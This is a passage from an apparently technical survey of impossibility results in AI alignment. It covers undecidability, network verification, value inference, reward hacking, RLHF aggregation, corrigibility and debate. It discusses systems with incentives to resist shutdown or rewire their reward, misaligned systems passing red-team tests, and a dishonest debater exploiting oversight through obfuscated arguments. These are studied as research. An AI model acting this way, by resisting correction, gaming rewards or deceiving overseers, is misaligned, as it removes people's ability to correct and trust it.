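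Alfonseca and colleagues also infer from Rice's theorem that we may be unable to tell when superintelligent machines have arrived. Fox disputes this use of the theorem and concludes that deciding whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral is not necessarily impossible. Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes, but the harm a machine does also depends on the world around it. The reduction avoids this difficulty by assuming that the AI can take at least one action that is certain to do harm.

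The most common objection is that designers don't need to judge all programs. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which concludes that powerful AI systems cannot be contained, notes that the proof works only for arbitrary programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), develops the point. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs, since engineers could build one that doesn't. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people have reasons for what they calculate and don't run programs arbitrarily.

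An example in the original paper now supports this objection. A busy beaver is the machine of a given size that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting, and no procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. The 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, reported that about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of them with a proof checked by the proof assistant Coq. The general problem is still undecidable, but the five-state case is solved. Some six-state machines encode questions that resemble the unsolved Collatz conjecture, so even a tiny program can be very hard to predict.

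### Programs built together with their proofs

A designer can also write a program so that it can be proved correct. The standard example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues announced a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and assumed that the compiler and hardware were correct. Rice's theorem did not prevent this, because the proof only had to work for one kernel.

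Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building AI in a similar way in the peer-reviewed paper *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary model is aligned. They would instead construct systems only from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned, so that alignment follows from the architecture and doesn't depend on testing the finished model. They also want every system to reach a final state in finite time.

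Requiring the AI to halt on every input would not make the question decidable. An AI could take a number n, run T on I for n steps, and do harm if T has halted by then. This AI always halts, but it does harm on some input exactly if T halts on I, so the reduction still works. A fixed time limit does make the question decidable. An AI that must stop within 1,000 steps can read at most 1,000 bits of input, so a checker could in principle try every case, though there could be up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them.

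It is hard to see how to extend these methods to a large trained network. Its designers choose a training procedure, which then sets billions of weights that nobody wrote or can explain one by one. The seL4 team had an exact specification, but nobody has one for alignment, and learning human values from behaviour has limits of its own. Composing proven operations is also a problem, because a neural network consists of additions, multiplications and comparisons that are harmless individually but can together compute almost anything. A proof would have to show that every permitted combination of them remains safe. CSER itself warns that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice even when no theorem rules out predicting them.

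### Checking a finite network

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, points out that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because their fixed context window and limited precision allow only finitely many possible inputs. The remaining question is how long a check would take.

In 2017 Guy Katz and four colleagues proved, in a peer-reviewed conference paper, that a verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The verification problem is to decide whether some input within given limits produces an output within given limits, where the limits are linear inequalities.

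A simplified reduction from SAT shows why. As in arithmetization, 1 stands for true, 0 for false and 1 − x for NOT x, but each input can be any number from 0 to 1. The bracket (x OR y OR z) becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z),

which is 1 if at least one letter is true and 0 if none is. Since inputs can also be fractions, the network subtracts x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each letter, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If a formula has three brackets, the output reaches 3 exactly when the inputs are a setting that makes the formula true. Suppose an output of 3 is dangerous. To certify the network as safe, a checker must then establish that the formula is unsatisfiable.

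This is a worst-case result about all ReLU networks, and it rules out a fast checker only if P ≠ NP. Katz and his colleagues also wrote an exact solver, Reluplex, and used it to prove properties of networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. Those networks had 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights each, whereas GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights.

### Agarwal's two theorems

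Agarwal considers a checker that labels systems as aligned or misaligned. It is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it certifies every aligned one, and tractable if its running time is polynomial in the size of the system. One theorem states that no checker can have all three properties. This follows from the result of Katz and his colleagues for ReLU networks, assuming P ≠ NP, and from Rice's theorem for systems that can run any program.

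According to the other theorem, a sound and tractable checker cannot be complete. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system behave identically on all of them. A tractable checker can test only finitely many inputs, so it must give some such pair the same verdict. In Agarwal's example, a system receives a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only for x between those two values, so a checker that tests no such x cannot tell them apart.

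This argument assumes that the checker can read only the system's outputs. A checker that reads θ can distinguish the two systems, and Agarwal's definition gives the checker the system itself, so the proof does not establish the full theorem. If the theorem held for checkers that read a network's weights, it would imply P ≠ NP. This is because if P = NP, some checker for linear conditions on ReLU networks would be sound, complete and tractable, even though the inputs can be infinitely many real numbers. The proof resembles the construction of the oracle B, where the machine could only query one string at a time. Both arguments fail once the checker or machine can look inside what it is examining.

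Agarwal also trained a small network with 32 ReLUs to output at least 0.5 everywhere on a square. A fast but approximate method certified regions covering up to 49 per cent of the square but was inconclusive for regions covering 64 per cent or more. This shows a weakness of that method rather than a general limit, because an exact checker could easily handle the network. Each ReLU divides the plane along a line, 32 lines produce at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece.

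For larger systems, Agarwal suggests exact proofs about small components, proofs for a limited range of inputs, or statistical tests that allow some errors. Benchmarks and red-teaming (trying to provoke bad behaviour) are statistical tests, and a misaligned system can pass them.

### All finite machines at once

In another single-author preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that restricting AI to finite machines does not solve the problem. The reply uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure (a finite set of objects with relations between them).

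The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any program T, a sentence can describe a table with a row for each step of T's run and a column for each cell of its memory. The sentence requires each row to follow from the one before and some row to show T halting. Such a finite table exists exactly when T halts, so a procedure that could decide whether any sentence holds in all finite structures would solve the halting problem.

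Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible configuration of hardware and surroundings. Exhaustive search can determine whether a system is safe in one fixed configuration, though the problem is PSPACE-hard for some specifications. But no procedure can always determine whether a system is safe in every finite configuration.

"All finite configurations" includes machines larger than any given size, but a developer's data centre has a fixed size. Under any fixed size limit, there are only finitely many configurations, and the problem becomes decidable. The theorem is also about procedures that must handle every possible specification. A particular specification may be easy to prove for machines of every size. For example, a program with no instruction for sending messages will never send one, however much memory it has.

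Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI able to rewrite itself will not stay within one configuration. If a self-modification rule makes some safe programs unsafe, then under mild conditions Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether applying the rule changes its safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only systems that have stopped changing what they compute can have lasting safety certificates.

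This conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem is about all starting programs and a developer has only one. For example, a program might output a fixed number and raise it by one at each modification. It never stops changing, but it will clearly always output a number, even if the same modification rule would break other programs. A developer could also allow only modifications that come with a proof of safety, and accept that some safe ones will be rejected. But nobody knows how to supply such a proof for a training update that changes billions of weights.

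### Safe policies and measure zero

In *The Alignment Trap*, also a single-author preprint, Yao (2025) claims that safe systems are too rare for training to find. Yao's theorem states that the weight settings that make a ReLU network robustly safe have measure zero. For a network with n weights, this means that the set of safe settings has no volume in n-dimensional space, just as a line has no area in a plane.

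The proof assigns each network a safety margin, which measures how far its inputs are from the nearest point where its behaviour would become unsafe. A network counts as robustly safe if this margin is at least ε. Yao argues that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always push the margin below ε, which may be true when the margin is exactly ε. But Yao also states in the proof that the margin varies continuously with the weights, so a network with a margin of 2ε stays robustly safe under every sufficiently small change. The robustly safe weight settings around it therefore fill a region with positive volume.

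A very small network refutes the theorem. It outputs b + w·ReLU(x) for inputs x from 0 to 1, and an output of 1 or more counts as unsafe. If w and b are both between 0 and 0.4, the output is at most 0.8, and x would have to be at least 1.5 for the output to be unsafe. These safe settings of w and b form a square with an area of 0.16.

Yao's own data support the same conclusion. Of 50,000 linear policies sampled at random, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 0.01. The preprint presents this as support for the theorem, but if such policies had measure zero, random sampling would almost certainly have found none.

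Even a correct theorem of this kind would imply little about a policy chosen by training. It would mean that weights drawn at random from a smooth distribution have probability zero of being safe, but training does not draw weights at random. Gradient descent on (w − 3)² approaches w = 3 from any starting point, even though a single point has measure zero on a line, and getting close is enough for most purposes. Computers also store weights with limited precision, so the set of all networks they can represent is finite and has measure zero, as does the set of unsafe ones.

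Yao tries to rule out training as a way to reach the safe set, using a separate theorem that training paths almost never meet it. But one of the theorem's axioms already states that almost every path starting outside the set stays outside. The justification is that a typical curve misses a set that is thin enough, and another axiom assumes that the safe set is even thinner than measure zero requires. Gradient descent does not follow a typical curve, because the loss function steers it towards particular points. A large safe set would not guarantee a safe result either. Even if 99 per cent of weight settings were safe, training could still end up in the other 1 per cent if those settings scored better.

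Another theorem in the preprint concerns checking a policy after training. Yao turns a formula with m variables into a policy that acts unsafely on every setting that makes the formula false. The policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is always true, so checking it is as hard as showing that a formula is unsatisfiable. This reduction is correct but applies only to error tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ. Yao argues that high-impact systems need a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, which is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m is at most 29. A computer can try all 537 million settings of 29 variables. With more variables, three billion random tests without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 10⁻⁹.

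Random tests only measure errors on inputs like the ones in the test. Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable system with the wrong aims would search for the rare cases where it can do harm. This is a reasonable objection to relying on random tests. If a policy fails on one input out of 2¹⁰⁰, nobody will find the failure by chance, but an attacker or the system itself might do so deliberately.

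## Theorems about learning human values and reaching agreement

To check whether an AI system is aligned, we need to know what people want from it, and nobody has a complete answer. Researchers have proposed inferring it from people's behaviour, training the system on a rough substitute for it, or letting people and AI systems exchange messages until they agree. Impossibility theorems limit each approach, but each theorem rests on an assumption that we might be able to drop.

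### Poor play or a wish to lose

A chess player who keeps losing may want to win but play badly, or she may want to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we cannot tell which from her moves alone, however many games we watch.

The theorem models a person with two functions. The reward function R represents what the person wants by scoring each action in each situation between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. All of the person's skills and biases belong to the planner. An observer sees only the policy, p(R), but is assumed to know all of it, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

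For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner can output that policy whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose the chess player looks only one move ahead, so she often captures a pawn and then loses her queen. One explanation is that she wants to win and picks the move that looks best for winning one move ahead. Another is that she wants to lose and picks the move that looks *worst* for losing one move ahead. The move that looks worst for losing is the one that looks best for winning, so the two explanations predict the same move in every possible position. In symbols, if −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then (−p)(−R) = p(R).

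More games would rule out the simpler explanation that she wants to lose and plans well, because such a player would avoid an easy checkmate, whereas she would take it. But that test assumes something about how she plans. Her moves also fit a player who wants nothing and moves out of habit, and one who wants only to make exactly those moves.

An assistant that doesn't know which explanation is right can't safely help her. Suppose a player who wants to win values a win at 1, a draw at 0 and a loss at −1, and a player who wants to lose has the opposite values. Helping her towards the wrong result leaves her 2 points short of her best result, while steering for a draw leaves her 1 point short in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that if every reward function remains possible, no policy can guarantee a shortfall of less than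 half the largest possible one.

### Why simplicity does not help

The reversed explanation looks contrived, so one might hope to exclude it by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function.

Suppose the simplest explanation of the chess player takes 1,200 bits. Running that explanation's planner on its reward function gives her policy, so a program for the policy needs only slightly more than 1,200 bits. A planner that ignores its input and outputs this policy adds a few more bits, and a reward function that is always 0 adds almost nothing. The explanation in which she wants nothing is therefore nearly as short as the simplest one. Any explanation can also be changed by negating its reward function and having its planner reverse the negation, which gives the same policy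 and adds only a few bits. Both results hold in every programming language that can express these operations briefly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right explanation of a real person is much longer than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is irrational. This part of the argument is qualitative and unproved. Even without it, we can't use simplicity to tell a person's wishes from their exact opposite.

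We might learn more by looking at how a person reaches a decision. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob seems very confident, but she calls his bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that she will. If we could see that she had calculated the odds from the cards, the first explanation would be much better. But we would first have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards.

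Inferring values from behaviour requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, assumptions about people's aims or errors that observation can't supply. A common one is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. This excludes the reversed chess player, but an observer who relies on it will mistake people's systematic errors for preferences. Another is that people who say they want to win usually do want to. Speech is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it unless we assume some honesty.

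Suitable assumptions plausibly exist, because people constantly judge what others want and often agree. The theorem rules out learning values from behaviour without any such assumptions, but nobody needs to learn them that way. It is much less clear that anyone can state the assumptions accurately enough for a powerful system to act on the values it learns.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Developers often train a system on a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the one they care about. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study when increasing the proxy reward can never decrease the true reward.

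Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise it is unhackable. The definition allows ties, so an unhackable proxy may be indifferent between policies that the true reward distinguishes.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but earns less true reward. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any change that raises the proxy reward then adds at least 1 point from those two rooms and loses at most 1 point from the kitchen, so the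 true reward can't fall.

This changes if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans all three rooms with probability 1/6 and otherwise does nothing has an expected score of 1/3 under the proxy and 1/2 under the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The random policy therefore scores higher under the proxy but lower under the true reward, so the pair is hackable.

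Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens when the set of policies includes all random ones, except in the uninteresting cases where the two reward functions rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. Unless two linear functions increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other, and a set that contains every small variation of a policy allows that change. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because these sets still contain small variations in every direction.

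For a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as the policies don't all behave alike. One can find such a proxy by gradually changing the true reward into a function that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Two policies must tie before they swap places, so at the first tie no pair has swapped yet. One can choose the path of this change so that the policies never all tie at once.

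Such a restriction can be very narrow in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable for a set of only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the proxy, but not for the policies that training passes through. Real systems technically satisfy the finite condition because computers can represent only finitely many policies. But these policies lie so close together that an unhackable proxy would have to be almost the same as the true reward.

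A more promising response is to relax the definition, which *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues, who proposed it, also consider it arguably too strict. It counts a proxy that rewards washing dishes as hackable if some policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty, even though training on that proxy is very unlikely to find such a policy.

We can get a guarantee if we instead tolerate small losses. If the proxy's value for every policy is within η of the true value, then any policy that improves the proxy lowers the true reward by at most 2η. The proxy must be this accurate for every policy the system might reach, which is plausible for behaviour similar to the training data but less so for the unusual behaviour that strong optimization can find. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled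 setting, then testing the policy before using it.

### Agreement between people and AI systems

The peer-reviewed conference paper *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives such as honesty or privacy. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of the D states of its task. The agents start with private information and their own priors, or beliefs about how likely each state is. They exchange messages and update their beliefs.

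The agents reach ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement when, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. For example, if ε is 0.1, a person who expects a privacy score of 0.80 and an AI that expects 0.75 are close enough.

The main lower bound states that for some objectives and priors, every method of communication needs at least on the order of

MN² log(1/ε)

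bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

A small example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the objective is a number between 0 and 0.5, with all values equally likely. A person knows the number, and an AI must estimate it to within 0.01 with probability 0.9. A message of t bits distinguishes at most 2ᵗ cases, and the AI makes one estimate in each. Each estimate is good enough for a range of length 0.02. To reach probability 0.9, the ranges must cover 0.45 of the 0.5, which takes at least 23 of them. Four bits give only 16 cases, so the message needs five.

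With 1,000 unrelated objectives of this kind, the total is about 5,000 bits, less than a kilobyte. The bound becomes prohibitive only when M is enormous, for example if each combination of 100 yes-or-no facts had its own objective. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable requires those values to be both extremely numerous and largely unrelated. Someone who hates being lied to about money probably hates being lied to about their health, so learning one preference helps to predict the other. It seems plausible that a manageable number of such regularities explain most of what people want. If so, the bound is no obstacle, though the exceptions could still matter.

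The factor N² has weaker support. The proof in an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), gives every agent a private number, makes the objective depend on the sum of these numbers, and adds up the bits required for every pair of agents. But one message can serve many pairs. Suppose 100 agents each have a number between 0 and 0.5 and need to agree on the sum to within 0.01. Counting five bits for each of the 4,950 pairs gives nearly 25,000 bits. But the agents can each round their number to four decimal places, pass a running total along a line, and then pass the final total back. This takes 198 messages of 19 bits, or fewer than 4,000 bits. The communication required for this construction therefore grows only slightly faster than N. Some other construction might still require communication that grows as N².

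The number of states appears in a second lower bound,

MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. This bound covers only methods in which each bit changes beliefs gradually and the agents first construct a common prior. With 20 yes-or-no features, D is about a million, and with 30 it is about a billion. Nayebi also gives an algorithm whose cost is proportional to D, plus a term that depends on the other quantities, so agreement is always possible in principle.

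If the agents start with a common prior, ν is 0 and D disappears from the bound. Aaronson had already proved that two such agents need only about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. Nayebi considers a common prior unrealistic for people and AI systems, since even two people are unlikely to share one. Priors that are close but not identical also help, because D is multiplied by ν. A system trained on human writing may start with beliefs much closer to ours than the theorem's worst case assumes.

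Nayebi also argues that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" for agents with limited computing power, because they can't sample enough rare states. In the supporting example, two priors differ by about e⁻ᴰ, where D is the number of states, and one type of protocol needs about eᴰ samples to find the difference. For 100 states, that is more than 10⁴³ samples. But if the priors are that close, agents with the same information already have almost identical expected scores, so they agree without sampling anything. The example shows that agreement on averages can miss a rare disaster, but not that a system would seek out such a state, which is what makes reward hacking dangerous. Nayebi recommends concentrating testing on the states where mistakes would matter most.

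### A short list of objectives for corrigibility

Long lists of objectives are hard to agree on in this framework, so Nayebi looked for a short one. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi chose corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Nate Soares and three coauthors had set out five requirements for corrigibility in 2015. The system should shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and not cause the button to be pressed. Any successors it builds should also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise the system should pursue its normal task.

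Nayebi first proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a class of environments where shutdown gives 0 reward forever, some catastrophic states give positive reward, and the system can rewire its reward to a higher constant value. A system that maximizes reward in these environments has obvious reasons to avoid shutdown.

The positive result concerns a one-round game. The system can act immediately and disable its off switch, wait for a person's decision, or shut itself down. Its utility is a weighted sum of five terms:

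1. Deference is 1 for waiting and −1 for acting immediately or shutting down.
2. Switch preservation subtracts any expected change in whether the switch works.
3. Truthfulness is 1 if all the system's messages are true and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution subtracts a penalty for changing what the system could still achieve for a range of other goals.
5. Task reward measures ordinary usefulness and always lies between −B and B.

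The weights have to be far enough apart. If B is 1 and any relevant caution penalty is at least 0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. In the first term, waiting scores 20 points more than acting. Truthfulness, caution and task reward can together change the total by at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points, so they cannot make up for the 20 points lost by acting. The theorem is that every optimal policy waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth, acts cautiously, and does the task as well as these priorities allow.

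The positive result still uses a single reward, despite what the contrast with the negative theorem might suggest, because the five weighted terms add up to one number. The result depends on choosing a reward that directly favours waiting, in a game where the system can't rewire that reward. The negative theorem rules out the naive rewards it describes, and the positive one shows what a better reward can achieve if a system actually maximizes it.

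Corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because the person in charge may approve a harmful action. To prove that the expected benefit is not negative, Nayebi also assumes that shutting down has a non-negative expected value and that the person is vigilant, meaning they always switch the system off when the evidence available to them makes acting look worse than not acting. The first assumption is reasonable when doing nothing is safe, but shutting down in the middle of surgery might not be safe. The second is demanding even for attentive people, and they may not have the evidence they need.

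Nayebi also allows for errors in learning the utility and in planning. With the weights above, if the learned total is never wrong by more than 0.01 and the policy falls short of the best one by at most 0.01, the chance of violating a safety requirement is at most 16 per cent. This bound requires the learned utility to be accurate in every possible history of the game, which is hard to guarantee. Another theorem covers many rounds and systems that create successors, and it uses average errors instead. Nayebi proves that corrigibility is undecidable for arbitrary hacked systems, though checks over a limited period remain feasible.

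### Combining the preferences of many people

Even if we knew exactly what each person wanted, we would still have to combine their preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the pooled comparisons to train a reward model that scores new answers. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem to RLHF.

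Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. He required the group to rank A above B whenever everyone in it does. The group's ranking of A and B also had to depend only on how individuals rank those two options, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Finally, the collective ranking had to be transitive, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always decides, meets all these conditions.

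*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. RLHF in effect uses the Borda count, which gives a colour one point each time a person ranks it above another colour. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins, although three of the five people rank blue first. Removing green, which nobody ranks first, changes the winner to blue, by 3 points to 2.

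Every way around Arrow's theorem gives something up:

| Rule | What it gives up | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Red |
| Majority vote on each pair | Transitivity, since majorities can form a cycle | Blue |
| Median choice, if people's preferences fit on a single scale | The ability to handle every set of rankings | Blue |
| Maximal lottery, a random choice that no other lottery beats by majority | A fixed collective ranking | Blue |
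| Random dictatorship, which follows one person chosen by lot | A fixed collective ranking | Blue with probability 3/5, red with probability 2/5 |

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a rule that gives people no reason to misreport their preferences. In a related theorem about individual rights, Amartya Sen proved that no rule can handle every set of preferences, respect unanimous ones, and guarantee even two people the final say over one private matter each.

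Many of these sacrifices are acceptable, and elections often involve some of them. In RLHF, however, they can go unnoticed. Without independence of irrelevant alternatives, the developers' choice of which answers people compare can affect which answer wins. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the people making the comparisons may be contractors who don't represent the public.

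Developers can also avoid combining preferences by giving each user a different version of the system. This works for something like the tone of a writing assistant, but not for deciding whether the system should help someone build a weapon, because that decision affects everyone else.

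## Debate before a human judge: where relativization enters alignment research

Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on people to judge which answer is better, and they often can't when a system writes a long contract or a large change to a program. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested adding a second AI system that looks for flaws in the first one's answer, so that the judge only has to settle a narrow disagreement. The paper's case for debate comes from complexity theory, and relativization helps explain why the method uses two systems instead of one.

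### Narrowing a claim to one step

In a debate, two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most useful true information, and one side's win is the other's loss. Developers would train both systems by having them debate each other, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

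One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge makes her split her count in half, and Bob says which half is wrong.

1. Alice claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second count.
2. Alice claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the second count.
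3. Alice claims one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the second count.
4. Alice claims that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15. The judge sees that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

The judge only had to add up Alice's numbers and check one number for primality. A debate covering all numbers below 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 rounds. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob would have had no false count to dispute.

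Without Bob, the judge could choose halves at random but would reach the false claim about 15 only one time in 16. With 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, the judge would almost never find it. Sum-check avoids this problem by using polynomials, but in a debate the judge relies on an opponent who knows where the lie is.

The same idea extends to all of PSPACE, because any PSPACE question can be translated into a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a formula. The debaters play this game, and the judge checks whether the final setting makes the formula true. With optimal play, the debater with the right answer wins, so a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE. A judge who only checks evidence from a single system, without asking it anything, can settle only questions in NP.

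### Human judgement as an oracle

By IP = PSPACE, a judge who tosses coins can get the same power as debate from one untrusted system, but the proof doesn't carry over to computations that rely on human judgement. At the end of sum-check, the judge has to evaluate a polynomial at a random point. Suppose one step of the computation is to ask a person whether a clause in a contract is fair. The judge can ask about any actual clause, but nobody can say what the answer would be if one bit of the clause were 5. Extending human judgement to such points would require a formula or program for it, and nobody has one, so theorists treat human judgement as an oracle.

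Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) write in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that when computations have access to a black box of this kind, IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are "actually false". This is a little too strong, because IP = PSPACE fails relative to almost all oracles, but not all. Human judgement is far from random and might be an exception, but designers of a protocol can't rely on that without knowing something about the structure of human judgement.

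The PSPACE result for debate holds relative to every oracle, so the formula can contain gates that consult a person. Once the debaters have set all the variables, the judge asks the person the questions in those gates. Relativization is an advantage here because the alignment problem, unlike P versus NP, includes an oracle, and a theorem that holds for every oracle also holds when the oracle is a person. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute as saying that, to be relevant to AI safety, "an interactive proof result must relativize".

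### How much work each party does

The original theorem lets the debaters compute for as long as they like. In the example with 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, Bob would have to know how many primes each half contains. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead require an honest debater to run in polynomial time and still win against an opponent with unlimited time.

In the debate model, a task is a list of instructions that takes T steps to carry out, and some of those steps consult human judgement. For instance, a researcher might want to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. The debaters predict what people would say about each study, and only the judge asks actual people.

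In the simplest protocol, Alice writes down every step of the computation, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This is a debate with cross-examination, in which the judge may read selected parts of the record and the parties may question separate copies of each debater. Without cross-examination, Alice states what the computation's memory contains at the halfway point, Bob chooses a half to dispute, and they continue as in the prime example. The table gives the resources each protocol needs, up to constant factors, where S is the memory the task needs and l is the length of a question to a person.

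| Setting | Each honest debater's work | Judge's work | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human answers, no cross-examination | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Fixed human answers, cross-examination | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Variable human answers, cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The last row covers the case where people give different answers to the same question. Alice predicts the probability of an answer, such as 3/4 that a rater will find a flaw in a given study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many raters and compares their answers with her prediction. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5.

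K measures how sensitive the task is. If the probability of every human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result can change by at most Kδ. Suppose the result is "yes" only if 1,000 people all say yes. Lowering each person's probability of saying yes from 1 to 0.999 lowers the probability of a "yes" result to about 0.37, so K must be above 600 and K² above 360,000. The judge would do better to ask all 1,000 people. The method saves questions only when K is much smaller than the square root of T.

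A constant number of questions can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 requires asking people the disputed question about 20 million times. Those constants are probably far from the best possible, and the version checked in Lean uses different ones.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits a judge must read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. To check a circuit with a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits in which one debater names a gate, then three more for the gate's claimed output and two inputs. In general, the judge must read at least log n bits for any function that depends on all n of its input bits, and a constant multiple of log n is enough for every problem in PSPACE/poly, the version of PSPACE with a separate program for each input length.

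Proving that the judge must read even slightly more than this would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. If deciding some NP problem required the judge to read log n + 6 bits, that problem would need circuits with at least 8n gates, whereas the best known lower bound for an explicit problem is about 5n.

### Obfuscated arguments

Doubly-efficient debate works only if the debaters can write out the whole argument in steps that people could check. An AI system may reach its answer through shortcuts learned from vast amounts of data, and an argument people could check may be far too long to write out. Recursive debates, like the one about primes, avoid this problem because the debaters expand only the part they disagree about, but Bob then has to know which part is false.

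In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose Alice claims that a 2,048-bit number N is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can quickly show with a standard test that N is not prime. Alice answers by dividing the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges and claiming that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but if Bob could always tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he had factored N. He can only say that one of the claims must be wrong, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct argument.

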